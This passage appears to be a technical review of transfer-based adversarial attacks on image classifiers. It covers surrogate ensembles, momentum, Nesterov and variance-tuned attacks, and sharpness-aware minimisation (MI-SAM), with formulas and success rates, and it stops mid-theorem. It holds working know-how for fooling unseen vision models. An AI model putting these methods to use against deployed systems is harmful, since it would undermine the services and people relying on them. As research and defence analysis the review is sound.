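# Common Weaknesses of Model Ensembles and Sharpness-Aware Minimisation in Transfer Attacks

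## How a transfer attack works and what it assumes

A transfer attack uses machine-learning models that the attacker can inspect to cause errors in a target model that the attacker cannot. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "pug" or "viaduct". The attacker starts with a picture that such networks label correctly, alters it slightly until one or more of the attacker's own networks mislabel it, and then submits it to the target. The target often mislabels it too, though it may have a different design and come from a different team. The attack depends on this shared failure, and researchers disagree about its cause.

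The altered picture is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker builds it on *surrogate models* and uses it against a *target model*. The limit, called the *perturbation budget* and written ε, caps the change to any single pixel. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses the customary budget of 16/255, which means that no colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by more than 16.

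Changes that small can matter because a picture has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued this for a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs and their weights have average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect grows in proportion to n even though the cap on each pixel's change stays the same, and a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 input values. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and so are easier to train.

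### What the attacker can see

Researchers sort attacks by the attacker's access to the target. With *white-box access*, the attacker has full access to the target's design, weights and gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. With *query access*, the attacker sees only the target's answers, either full scores or just the winning label, and adjusts the picture after each answer. A transfer attack uses neither. Under the strict condition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to the surrogates but no access to the target's weights or gradients, and cannot query the target while building the example. This rules out a hybrid method that earlier researchers used against commercial services, in which the attacker sends the target many inputs and trains a surrogate on its answers.

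The attacker still assumes that the surrogates and the target do roughly the same job, but the match can be loose. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its design or training data. Its labels also differed from those of their surrogates. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the picture for 76 of 100 adversarial examples built on four surrogates together, compared with 57 when they used a single surrogate. The researchers judged relevance by eye, so the numbers are approximate.

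Those 200 examples came from a *targeted* attack, which aims at one particular wrong label. An *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong label and transfers much more easily. When Liu and colleagues tested targeted attacks among five research networks, using one as the surrogate, another network gave the chosen wrong label in at most 4% of cases. Most work on ensembles and flatness uses untargeted attacks and reports an *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Careful experimenters start with pictures that every model in the test labels correctly, so that they can attribute any later error to the alteration.

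### The attacker's goal and its substitute

Let $p_y$ be the probability that a model $f$ gives to the true label $y$ of a picture $x$. Training lowers the classification loss, $-\log p_y$. The attacker's aim is the opposite, so the *attack loss* is $L(f(x), y) = \log p_y$. It stands near zero when the model is confident and right, and it falls without limit as the model loses faith in the true label. Lower is better for the attacker. (Many papers flip the sign and maximise; the attack is the same.)

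Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's real goal as

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,[L(f(x), y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{nat}\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $x_{nat}$ is the unaltered picture, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all models that the target might be, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and the condition on the right says that no pixel may move by more than ε. Nobody can compute this average. The attacker therefore collects $n$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_n$, called an *ensemble*, and minimises

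$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_i(x), y)$$

under the same budget.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple bound on how much the attacker loses by using the surrogate average in place of the true one. Suppose the surrogate average is within some distance d of the true average for every picture. The attacker's choice may then look better than it is by up to d, and the best possible picture may look worse than it is by up to d, so the attacker's choice is at most 2d worse than the best possible. The bound depends only on d, which in turn depends on models the attacker has never seen. Even a low average over $\mathcal{F}$ is only a proxy for fooling the target, because the attacker faces a single model.

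There is more than one way to average an ensemble. The formula above averages *losses*. The main alternative averages *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before it converts them into probabilities, and then takes a single loss from the averaged scores. With two surrogates and two labels the difference is easy to see. Call the true label's logit minus the other label's logit the margin; a negative margin means that the attack has fooled the model. Compare two altered pictures:

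| | Margin, model A | Margin, model B | Models fooled | Average of the losses | Loss of the averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | −4 | +4 | one | −2.02 | −0.69 |
| Picture 2 | −1 | −1 | both | −1.31 | −1.31 |

An attacker who averages losses picks picture 1, which fools one model badly but not the other, while an attacker who averages logits picks picture 2, which fools both. In the next step from picture 1, loss averaging gives a small change in model A's margin about 55 times the weight of the same change in model B's, so the attack works almost entirely on the model that is already wrong. Logit averaging weights the two changes equally. But it would also favour picture 1 if model A's margin there fell to −10 while model B's stayed at +4.

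In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) proposed logit averaging and tested it by attacking three networks and measuring success on a fourth. It beat loss averaging in all twelve combinations of attack and held-out network, by 1.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They also tried averaging the predicted probabilities, which usually came between the two. Liu and colleagues, who introduced ensemble attacks, give a formula that averages probabilities. Chen and colleagues credit Liu's group with loss averaging, but Wang and colleagues trace both loss and logit averaging to Dong's group.

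### One step or many

To lower the attack loss, the attacker needs to know which way to move each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as a straight slope around the original picture. On a straight slope the best move within the budget is to shift every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$x^{adv} = x_{nat} - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_{nat}), y)\big).$$

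This is the one-step gradient-sign attack, and it needs a single gradient. The iterated version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. It begins at $x_0 = x_{nat}$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x_{nat},\,\epsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\},$$

where "clip" pulls any pixel that has strayed past the budget back to its edge. Ten steps of ε/10 are typical. For an ensemble, the averaged loss takes the place of $L$.

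The iterated attack follows the curve of the loss, so it should be stronger, and it is against the surrogate used to compute it. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of adversarial examples computed on each of two widely used networks alone and tested against other networks with ordinary training.

| Surrogate | Attack | On the surrogate | On other standard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (Dong and colleagues) | one-step | 72.3 | 25.3 to 28.2 |
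| | iterated | 100.0 | 16.2 to 22.8 |
| ResNet-50 (Wang and colleagues) | one-step | 49.2 | 11.9 to 54.6 |
| | iterated | 99.6 | 7.5 to 36.5 |

In the ResNet-50 test, the iterated attack did worse than the one-step attack on all seven other networks. Dong and colleagues tried twelve pairings of surrogate and target among standard models, and the iterated attack did worse in ten.

The usual explanation is that iterated attacks overfit to one network's particular weights, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) suggested early on in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 twice, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the training images. Of the one-step examples that fooled one copy, 56 to 58% fooled the other. For the iterated attack, the figure was 41 to 46%, which is low for two such similar networks. The gap nearly disappears if examples that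 failed on the surrogate are also counted. By that measure, the copies misclassified 52% of the one-step examples and 50 to 51% of the iterated ones. For other pairs of networks, the gap by the same measure was as large as ten percentage points.

A plot by Liu and colleagues suggests how an attack might overfit to one network. It shows the region around one photograph in which each of five networks still gave the correct label. The outer edges of the five regions nearly coincided, but only VGG-16's region had a small hole inside it where the label was wrong. An attack that follows VGG-16's gradient closely can stop in this hole and fool only VGG-16. One big step would be more likely to jump over the hole and cross the shared edge. Dong and colleagues adopted this explanation, and found that the iterated attack's success on other models fell gradually as they raised the number of steps from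 one to ten.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that, at equal strength, many-step attacks produce larger *interactions* between pixels, meaning damage that arises only when those pixels change together. Many-step attacks also move more in the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most sharply. The proof covers the interactions, but the claim that they amount to overfitting, and so explain poor transfer, is an interpretation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) offers a related conjecture, that directions found close to the original picture transfer best. Shrinking the steps during the attack gave the early directions more weight, but transfer was still worse than with one step or a few.

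One-step attacks may also transfer better because they change the picture more. The one-step attack moves every pixel by the full ε, while the iterated attack can move pixels back and forth and finish with a smaller total change under the same cap. Liu and colleagues compared a one-step attack with a 100-step optimiser after matching the root-mean-square size of the change. Averaged over their twenty pairs of networks, about 82% of the one-step examples transferred and about 80% of the optimised ones. They used a different attack with no cap per pixel, a larger change and only 100 pictures, so their result does not overturn the overfitting account, but it suggests that part of the gap in other tests comes from the size of the change.

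### The analogy with training

Overfitting is a term from model training, and Dong and colleagues explicitly compared transfer attacks to training. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on a set of examples, in the hope that it will also do well on unseen examples. In a transfer attack, the picture's pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogates to the training examples, and the target to an unseen test example. An adversarial example that fools only its surrogates has overfitted to them, like a network that has memorised its training set.

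Researchers use the analogy to look for improvements, since whatever helps networks generalise might help attacks transfer. Adding surrogates usually helps an attack transfer, just as adding training data usually helps a network generalise. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together, a fifth labelled at most 6% of the altered pictures correctly, even though the changes were smaller than in their single-surrogate attacks. Dong and colleagues borrowed momentum from network training, using a running sum of past gradients to set the direction of the next step. Yao and colleagues also defend the analogy theoretically, because their bounds for transfer have the same form as the classical bounds for generalisation.

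The analogy between surrogate models and training examples is imperfect. A training set may hold a million pictures, whereas Chen and colleagues use six surrogates in their main experiment, and Dong and colleagues use three or six in their ensemble tests. An attack that can adjust 150,528 pixel values to fool six models has ample room to overfit. Classical theory also assumes that training examples are drawn independently, but surrogates usually learn similar tasks from similar data and may share mistakes as a result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and replace the independence assumption with a term that measures how much the surrogates depend on one another. The guarantee weakens as that dependence grows.

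The target may also come from a different population of models. Dong and colleagues tested three adversarially trained models, whose training included adversarial examples to make them harder to mislead. The iterated attack built on Inception v3 fooled these models 4.1 to 7.5% of the time, compared with 16.2 to 22.8% for the standard networks. In the analogy, the test set comes from a different distribution from the training set, and ordinary generalisation theory provides few guarantees in that case.

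These differences have led to three disputes, one of which is about flatness, meaning how little the attack loss changes when the image changes slightly. Many researchers hold that flat solutions found in training generalise better. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to attacks using sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood. They look for a *common weakness*, an input that is close to a local optimum of every surrogate and where the ensemble's loss is flat. Yao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Fan and colleagues suggesting that flatness alone does not determine whether an attack transfers.

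Another open question is whether the surrogates should agree or differ. Chen and colleagues look for inputs where the surrogates' gradients point the same way, while Yao and colleagues recommend surrogates whose predictions vary. The early evidence doesn't clearly support either position. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles to one another, yet the attacks transferred.

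The last dispute is over what an attacker, or a defender estimating the danger, can know about a target that nobody has measured. Just as people training a network check it on held-out data, an attacker can hold out a surrogate model and test the attack on it. But that surrogate comes from the attacker's own collection, so success on it is evidence about the target only to the extent that the target resembles the collection.

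## Momentum and sharpness-aware minimisation in building an attack

If an iterated attack transfers badly because it overfits to its surrogate, a different search method should transfer better even with the same surrogate, images and budget. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compared four attacks on Inception v3: the plain iterated attack, the same attack from a random starting point, an optimiser that trades off the loss against the size of the change, and an attack with a form of momentum. All four fooled Inception v3 at least 99.5% of the time. On three other standard networks, the first three succeeded in 13.1 to 20.7% of cases and the momentum attack in 41.0 to 52.6%. Since all four almost always fooled the surrogate, the gain came from which altered image the search found rather than from a stronger attack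 on the surrogate.

Momentum also keeps extra steps from making an attack transfer worse. The plain iterated attack transfers less well as its steps increase from one to ten, but when Dong and colleagues added momentum, its success rate on other networks stayed high over the same range.

These results support the optimistic view that the attacker needs no information about the target. A surrogate shares only some of its weaknesses with other models, and a good optimiser avoids the rest. The two main techniques for this are momentum and sharpness-aware minimisation.

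### Momentum

Dong and colleagues called their momentum attack MI-FGSM, for momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. It starts with $g_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = x_{nat}$ and repeats

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x_{nat},\,\epsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Here $g$ is the running sum of past gradients, the decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values over all pixels. The minus sign is there because the attacker lowers the attack loss. Chen and colleagues minimise the same loss but mistakenly print a plus sign in their momentum formula, which would make the surrogate more confident of the true label.

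The division matters because gradients vary greatly in size during an attack, and without it the early ones would contribute little to the sum. With two labels, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is $(1 - p_y)$ times the gradient of the margin. It is therefore tiny at the start, when the surrogate gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and grows as the attack lowers that probability.

Consider one pixel whose normalised gradients over four steps are 0.5, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.4, in convenient units, and let μ be 1.

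| Step | Gradient | Move without momentum | Running sum | Move with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −α | 0.5 | −α |
| 2 | −0.4 | +α | 0.1 | −α |
| 3 | 0.5 | −α | 0.6 | −α |
| 4 | −0.4 | +α | 0.2 | −α |

Without momentum the pixel steps back and forth and ends where it began, but with momentum the running sum of gradients stays positive and the pixel moves 4α in one direction. The gradients alternate because the surrogate's loss has a narrow dip on top of a slight overall slope. The plain attack stays in the dip, while momentum carries the pixel through it and along the slope. If many networks share the broad slopes but not the narrow dips, the attack with momentum should transfer better.

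In this example μ has to be above 0.8 for the sum to keep its sign. But if μ is very large, the first gradient outweighs all the later ones, so every step repeats the first step's direction and the result is the one-step attack. MI-FGSM therefore lies between the plain iterated attack (μ = 0) and the one-step attack (very large μ). Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Success on other networks rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell. At μ = 1 the sum weights all past gradients equally.

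Momentum more than doubled the plain iterated attack's success rate in ten of the twelve pairings of surrogate and target among the researchers' standard networks, and it beat the one-step attack in all twelve. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, for instance, success on the other three networks rose from 16.2–22.8% to 35.6–48.8%. When the researchers attacked three networks together by averaging their logits, momentum raised success on the held-out fourth by 15.8 to 26.1 percentage points, so if the explanation is overfitting, three surrogates were too few to prevent it.

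Momentum helped much less against the three adversarially trained networks. Examples built with momentum on Inception v3 fooled them 7.8 to 15.2% of the time, compared with 4.8 to 11.3% for the one-step attack.

Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier update directions. They measured the cosine similarity between successive changes to the picture, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and found that it was higher with momentum. They argue that steadier directions move the picture out of the small regions where only the surrogate is wrong. They also attribute the improvement to the larger total change that steadier directions produce. In the example above, the plain attack leaves the pixel unchanged, while the attack with momentum moves it by 4α, although both obey the same cap.

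Their tests can't separate the two explanations. They repeated the comparison with a cap on the root-sum-square of the whole change, and momentum again did much better. But each step had a fixed length of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so a straight path used the whole budget and a zigzag path used less. Isolating the quality of the direction would require matching the total change actually made, as Liu's group did when they compared one step with many.

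### Nesterov look-ahead and variance tuning

Ordinary momentum measures the gradient at the current picture and then moves somewhere else. Nesterov's method, a standard refinement from optimisation, measures it at the place to which momentum is about to carry the picture. Lin and colleagues built this into the attack as NI-FGSM. It leaves the rest of MI-FGSM unchanged but takes the gradient at

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t - \alpha \mu\, g_t .$$

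*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), a recent proposal for a better attack optimiser, matches MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM to two classical methods, heavy-ball momentum and Nesterov's momentum respectively. Nesterov's momentum makes the correction one step earlier if the loss starts to rise just ahead.

The published formula divides the gradient by the sum of its 150,528 absolute values, which leaves entries with an average size of 1/150,528. Even after nine steps, a jump of $\alpha\mu g_t$ would then move a typical pixel by about a ten-thousandth of one colour level, too little to matter. Dividing by the average absolute value instead gives a jump about as long as an ordinary step. The choice matters for the look-ahead but not for MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of $g$.

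Lin and colleagues built examples on Inception v3 with 4 to 16 steps and found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at every number of steps. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) tested both methods on more pairs of networks. NI-FGSM did better in eleven of twelve pairs of standard networks, usually by five to eight points. Against adversarially trained networks it did better in only three of twelve pairs, and the differences were mostly under one point. NI-FGSM's look-ahead step thus helps find weaknesses that standard networks share, but it does not help against adversarially trained ones.

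Wang and He's own method, *variance tuning*, changes more. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM measure one gradient per step, at a point on or near the attack's path. Variance tuning also samples the surroundings. For a picture $x$ it draws N random shifts $u_i$, computes the gradient at each shifted picture, and takes the difference

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(x + u_i), y) - \nabla_x L(f(x), y).$$

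Wang and He call this the gradient variance, though it is not a variance in the statistical sense. It is a vector that records how the average gradient nearby differs from the gradient at the point itself. The attack, VMI-FGSM, adds the vector from the previous step to the current gradient before it normalises and accumulates:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) + V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) + V(x_{t-1})\|_1}.$$

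If $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ are close together, the gradients at the two points nearly cancel, leaving roughly the average gradient over the neighbourhood. That average is the gradient of a blurred loss, in which each point has the mean value of its surroundings. Blurring removes narrow minima but keeps broad ones. Wang and He settled on a surprisingly large neighbourhood, with random shifts of up to 1.5ε per pixel, although the attack itself may change each pixel by at most ε.

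With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised success rates from 35.7–43.6% with ordinary momentum to 60.2–71.7% on three other standard networks, and from 6.2–13.1% to 17.5–32.8% on three adversarially trained networks. When Wang and He attacked four standard networks together, variance tuning raised success rates on the adversarially trained networks from 24.2–39.4% to 50.7–67.6%. They used 20 samples, so each step needed 21 gradients instead of one. More samples gave little further improvement, and even a neighbourhood of 0.2ε helped noticeably.

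Wang and colleagues ran all of these attacks under the same settings in their benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows success rates in per cent. The seven other standard networks include four vision transformers, whose design differs greatly from ResNet-50's.

| Attack | On ResNet-50 | Average of seven other standard networks | Lowest and highest of the seven | One adversarially trained network |
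|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 49.2 | 28.5 | 11.9 to 54.6 | 40.0 |
| Iterated | 99.6 | 19.6 | 7.5 to 36.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 34.3 | 14.5 to 57.9 | 40.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 to 66.5 | 40.8 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 54.6 | 31.9 to 70.8 | 41.9 |

On the standard networks, the choice of optimiser nearly tripled the average success rate with the surrogate and budget unchanged, so poor transfer is at least partly due to the search. But even the best of these attacks failed on about two-thirds of the pictures against the hardest of the seven networks. On the adversarially trained network, the optimiser made almost no difference. Part of the 40% success rate there may come from errors the network also makes on unaltered pictures, since such a wide range of attacks gives nearly the same rate.

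The comparison with training also does not reliably show which optimiser to use. Lin and colleagues suggested that Adam, probably the most popular optimiser for training networks, might make a strong attack. In the benchmark, an Adam-based attack averaged 31.5% on the same seven networks, slightly below MI-FGSM. Momentum and averaging seem to help because they keep the picture out of narrow dips, which an optimiser that trains networks faster does not necessarily do.

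### Sharpness-aware minimisation for model weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, makes the avoidance of narrow dips an explicit goal. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed it for training. A large network can reach almost the same training loss with many different settings of its weights, and some of these do much better on new data than others. Foret and colleagues look for weights that have a low loss and whose neighbours all have a low loss too. If $\ell(w)$ is the classification loss on the training set with weights $w$, they solve

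$$\min_w \; \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} \ell(w + e),$$

together with a standard penalty on large weights. The inner maximum is the worst loss within a distance ρ. It is the sum of the loss at $w$ and the amount by which the loss can rise nearby, which Foret and colleagues call the sharpness.

They justify this with a theorem that, with high probability over the choice of training set, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within ρ of the weights $w$, plus a term that grows with $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$. A larger ρ shrinks the second term but raises the first. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that a flat solution always generalises better than a sharp one.

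Finding the true worst point is hard, so SAM approximates it. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so the highest point within ρ lies approximately uphill along the gradient, at $w + \hat e$, where $\hat e = \rho\,\nabla \ell(w)/\|\nabla \ell(w)\|_2$. SAM computes the gradient at $w + \hat e$, then returns to $w$ and uses that gradient to take its step. An exact calculation would include further terms because $\hat e$ changes with $w$. Foret and colleagues drop these terms to save time, and including them made the results worse in an early test.

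Each SAM update needs two gradients, one to find the uphill point and one to measure the slope there. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers ran ordinary training for twice as many passes through the data and reported its better score. SAM still did better in every setting they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. For one network, it cut the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

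### From weights to pixels

Chen and colleagues applied SAM to attacks by replacing the weights with the image and the training data with the surrogate models. They used SAM's algorithm without its supporting theorem, which assumes independent training examples and would guarantee little for half a dozen related surrogates.

The attacker wants a picture with a low attack loss whose neighbours, the pictures a small change away, also have a low attack loss. The worst neighbour is the one with the highest attack loss, where the surrogate is most confident of the true label. The attacker looks for a picture where even moving to the worst neighbour would undo very little of the attack.

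Foret and colleagues measured distance in weight space by the root of the summed squares. An attack's budget instead limits each pixel separately, so the neighbourhood should do the same. Let δ be the nudge, with no pixel moving by more than r, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the attack loss at pixel j. Over a short distance,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_j \delta_j\, g_j .$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum and has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The largest value of $\delta_j g_j$ with $|\delta_j| \le r$ is $r|g_j|$, which comes from moving the pixel by r in the direction of its gradient's sign. Hence

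$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} L(x + \delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + r \sum_j |g_j|, \qquad \delta = r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

With three pixels whose gradients are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and r = 1, the worst nudge is (+1, −1, +1), which raises the loss by 0.6. A nudge with a root-sum-square length of 1 could raise it by at most 0.37. The formula for the nudge also follows from Foret and colleagues' general formula for any such measure of distance. The nudge is the same as the one-step attack of Goodfellow's group, but in the opposite direction and with a smaller budget.

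The approximation shows that the method penalises the size of the slope, $\sum_j |g_j|$. This is a weakness because flatness, in the strict sense, concerns curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to SAM in training in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*. They expand the loss at the uphill point into the original loss, a term proportional to the size of the gradient, and a term that depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. They argue that the gradient term dominates through most of training, and that curvature has a comparable effect only near the end, when the gradients are small.

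An attack may never reach that final phase. The attack loss $\log p_y$ has no lower bound, so the image usually reaches the limit of its perturbation budget while the loss is still falling, and the gradient there need not be small. SAM may therefore mainly lead the attack to points where the loss is less steep.

### MI-SAM step by step

Chen and colleagues combine SAM with momentum in a method they call MI-SAM. They apply it to the averaged logits of the whole ensemble, so L below is the ensemble's attack loss. Each iteration has three stages.

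1. **Up.** Compute the gradient at the current picture $x_t$ and move a distance r uphill, towards the true label: $x_t^r = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\}$.
2. **Down from there.** Compute the gradient at the raised point and move downhill from it by a larger step α: $x_t^f = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t^r - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t^r))\}$.
3. **Accumulate the net move.** Add the whole displacement to the running sum, $m \leftarrow \mu m + (x_t^f - x_t)$, and move the picture by that sum: $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\{x_t + m\}$.

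The plus sign in the last stage is correct, because $m$ holds moves that already go downhill and not gradients.

Foret and colleagues' SAM returns to the starting point before taking the downhill step, so the uphill step affects only where it measures the gradient. Chen and colleagues' MI-SAM keeps the uphill step as part of the displacement. In their main experiment, the downhill step α is three times the uphill step r. If a pixel's gradient has the same sign at both points, the pixel moves r uphill and then 3r back, a net move of 2r. If the sign flips, both steps go in the same direction and the pixel moves 4r. Pixels whose slope reverses within a distance r, where the curvature is strong, therefore move twice as far. This partly answers the objection that SAM responds only to the slope.

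It also fits the goal Chen and colleagues state in an appendix, which is to minimise only the rise in the loss, $\max L(x+\delta) - L(x)$, and not the loss itself. They report that this gives better results. Taken literally, though, the goal would be useless to an attacker, because an unaltered picture that the surrogate labels with near certainty already lies on an almost flat part of the loss, since the gradient of $\log p_y$ vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 1. MI-SAM works as an attack because α is larger than r, so each iteration still lowers the loss overall.

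MI-SAM computes two gradients per surrogate in each iteration. With six surrogates and ten iterations, this takes 120 gradient evaluations, compared with 60 for MI-FGSM and 1,260 for variance tuning with 20 samples. The attacker can compute the gradients of different surrogates in parallel, but must compute the first gradient before the second.

In one test, Chen and colleagues used four ResNets of different depths as surrogates. MI-SAM beat momentum alone on all fifteen standard targets, by 3.0 to 11.8 percentage points. On a vision transformer, for example, the success rate rose from 52.9% to 61.9%. On eight adversarially trained targets, the gains were 0.4 to 3.4 points. In a second test, the surrogates were the four standard networks from Dong's study. The gains were similar, at 2.4 to 11.4 points on fifteen standard targets and 1.0 to 3.8 points on the adversarially trained ones.

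The gains are consistent, but they don't show that flatness caused them, because the two attacks also differ in how far they move the picture. MI-FGSM moves each pixel by a fixed step of ε/10, so a pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit ε on the tenth iteration. MI-SAM moves each pixel by the accumulated sum, which grows while the gradient keeps the same sign. With μ = 1 and the published step sizes, the same pixel reaches the limit on the fourth iteration. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a larger total change, as with momentum itself.

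Variance tuning beat MI-SAM on thirteen of the fifteen standard targets in the first test. Its margin was small on most convolutional networks but large on transformers (81.7% against 61.9% on the one mentioned above). Variance tuning used about ten times as many gradients, so the comparison is uneven. Still, an attack that descends the average loss of a wide neighbourhood did better than one that targets the worst loss in a narrow one. An earlier attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), also used a worst-case nudge to search for flat regions.

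### When a flat solution is better

A small example shows why flatness might help and what that argument assumes. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two valleys, one sharp and one flat, and the target's loss has the same valleys shifted sideways by a small distance $s$, the surrogate-target shift. The attacker reaches the bottom of a valley on the surrogate, but on the target that point is $s$ away from the bottom. Measured from the bottom of the sharp valley, which is the deeper one, the attack loss on the target is $8s^2$ in the sharp valley and $0.3 + 0.5s^2$ in the flat one.

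| Shift s | Sharp valley | Flat valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.305 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.425 |

The shift is zero on the surrogate, where the sharp valley is better, so an optimiser that only lowers the surrogate's loss will select that valley. The two valleys are equally good when $7.5s^2 = 0.3$, which gives a shift of s = 0.2. At larger shifts the flat valley is better, and its advantage grows quickly.

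An attacker who minimises the worst loss within a radius r compares $8r^2$ with $0.3 + 0.5r^2$, and so chooses the flat valley whenever r is above 0.2. The radius is in effect the attacker's guess at the shift. Averaging the loss over a neighbourhood leads to the same choice only if the neighbourhood extends more than about 0.35 in each direction, because most of its points are closer to the centre than its edge is.

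The attacker does not know s, and published settings are little help. Chen and colleagues use a radius of ε/15, whereas Wang and He's neighbourhood extends to 1.5ε, more than twenty times as far. Some of this gap arises because one method uses the worst case in its neighbourhood and the other uses an average, but surely not all of it. Wang and He chose their value by trying several and measuring success on the targets, which an attacker in a strict transfer setting cannot do.

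The measurements fit the example in one respect. Success on standard targets peaked at 1.5ε, while success on adversarially trained targets was still rising there. If adversarially trained networks lie further from a standard surrogate, the best radius for attacking them should be larger, and no single radius would suit every target.

Flatness also doesn't help if the valley is too shallow, because a target makes an error only when the attack loss falls below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 on the scale of the example, the attack works in the sharp valley for shifts up to about 0.22 and in the flat one for shifts up to about 0.45. If the threshold is 0.2, the attack still works in the sharp valley for shifts up to 0.16, but it never works in the flat one, so an attacker who gives up too much depth for flatness ends up with a picture that fails on every target.

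The example's main assumption is that the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's. The two networks might have valleys of different shapes, or one might have no valley where the other has one. The attacker could then infer little about the target from the flatness of the surrogate's valley. An attacker with only one surrogate cannot check this assumption, but an attacker with several can at least measure how far apart the surrogates' valleys are and see whether they share any.

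## The case that models share common weaknesses

The second half of Chen and colleagues' method looks for pictures where the surrogates' valleys lie close together. They argue that an attack can use a handful of surrogates to find common weaknesses, where the valleys are both flat and close. Their attack greatly raised success rates, from 23% to 78% on one adversarially trained network. The mathematical support for the method is weaker than the experimental support, and most of the improvement came from one half of the method.

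### From one average to two quantities

The attacker wants a low average loss over all the models that the target might be. For each such model $f_i$, let $p_i$ be the local minimum of the attack loss nearest to the picture $x$, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian at that minimum. A second-order Taylor expansion around $p_i$ gives

$$L(f_i(x), y) \approx L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i).$$

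There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The first term on the right is the loss at the model's own minimum. The second is the additional loss at $x$, which grows with the curvature around the minimum and the distance from $x$ to it.

Chen and colleagues set the depth aside. They cite proofs that the local minima of neural networks are about as good as the global one, and conclude that there may be little left to gain. But those proofs concern the weights that a network can reach in training, and the minima here are pictures. Minimising the second term directly would require third derivatives, so they bound it instead. Their Theorem 3.1 says that if curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models, then

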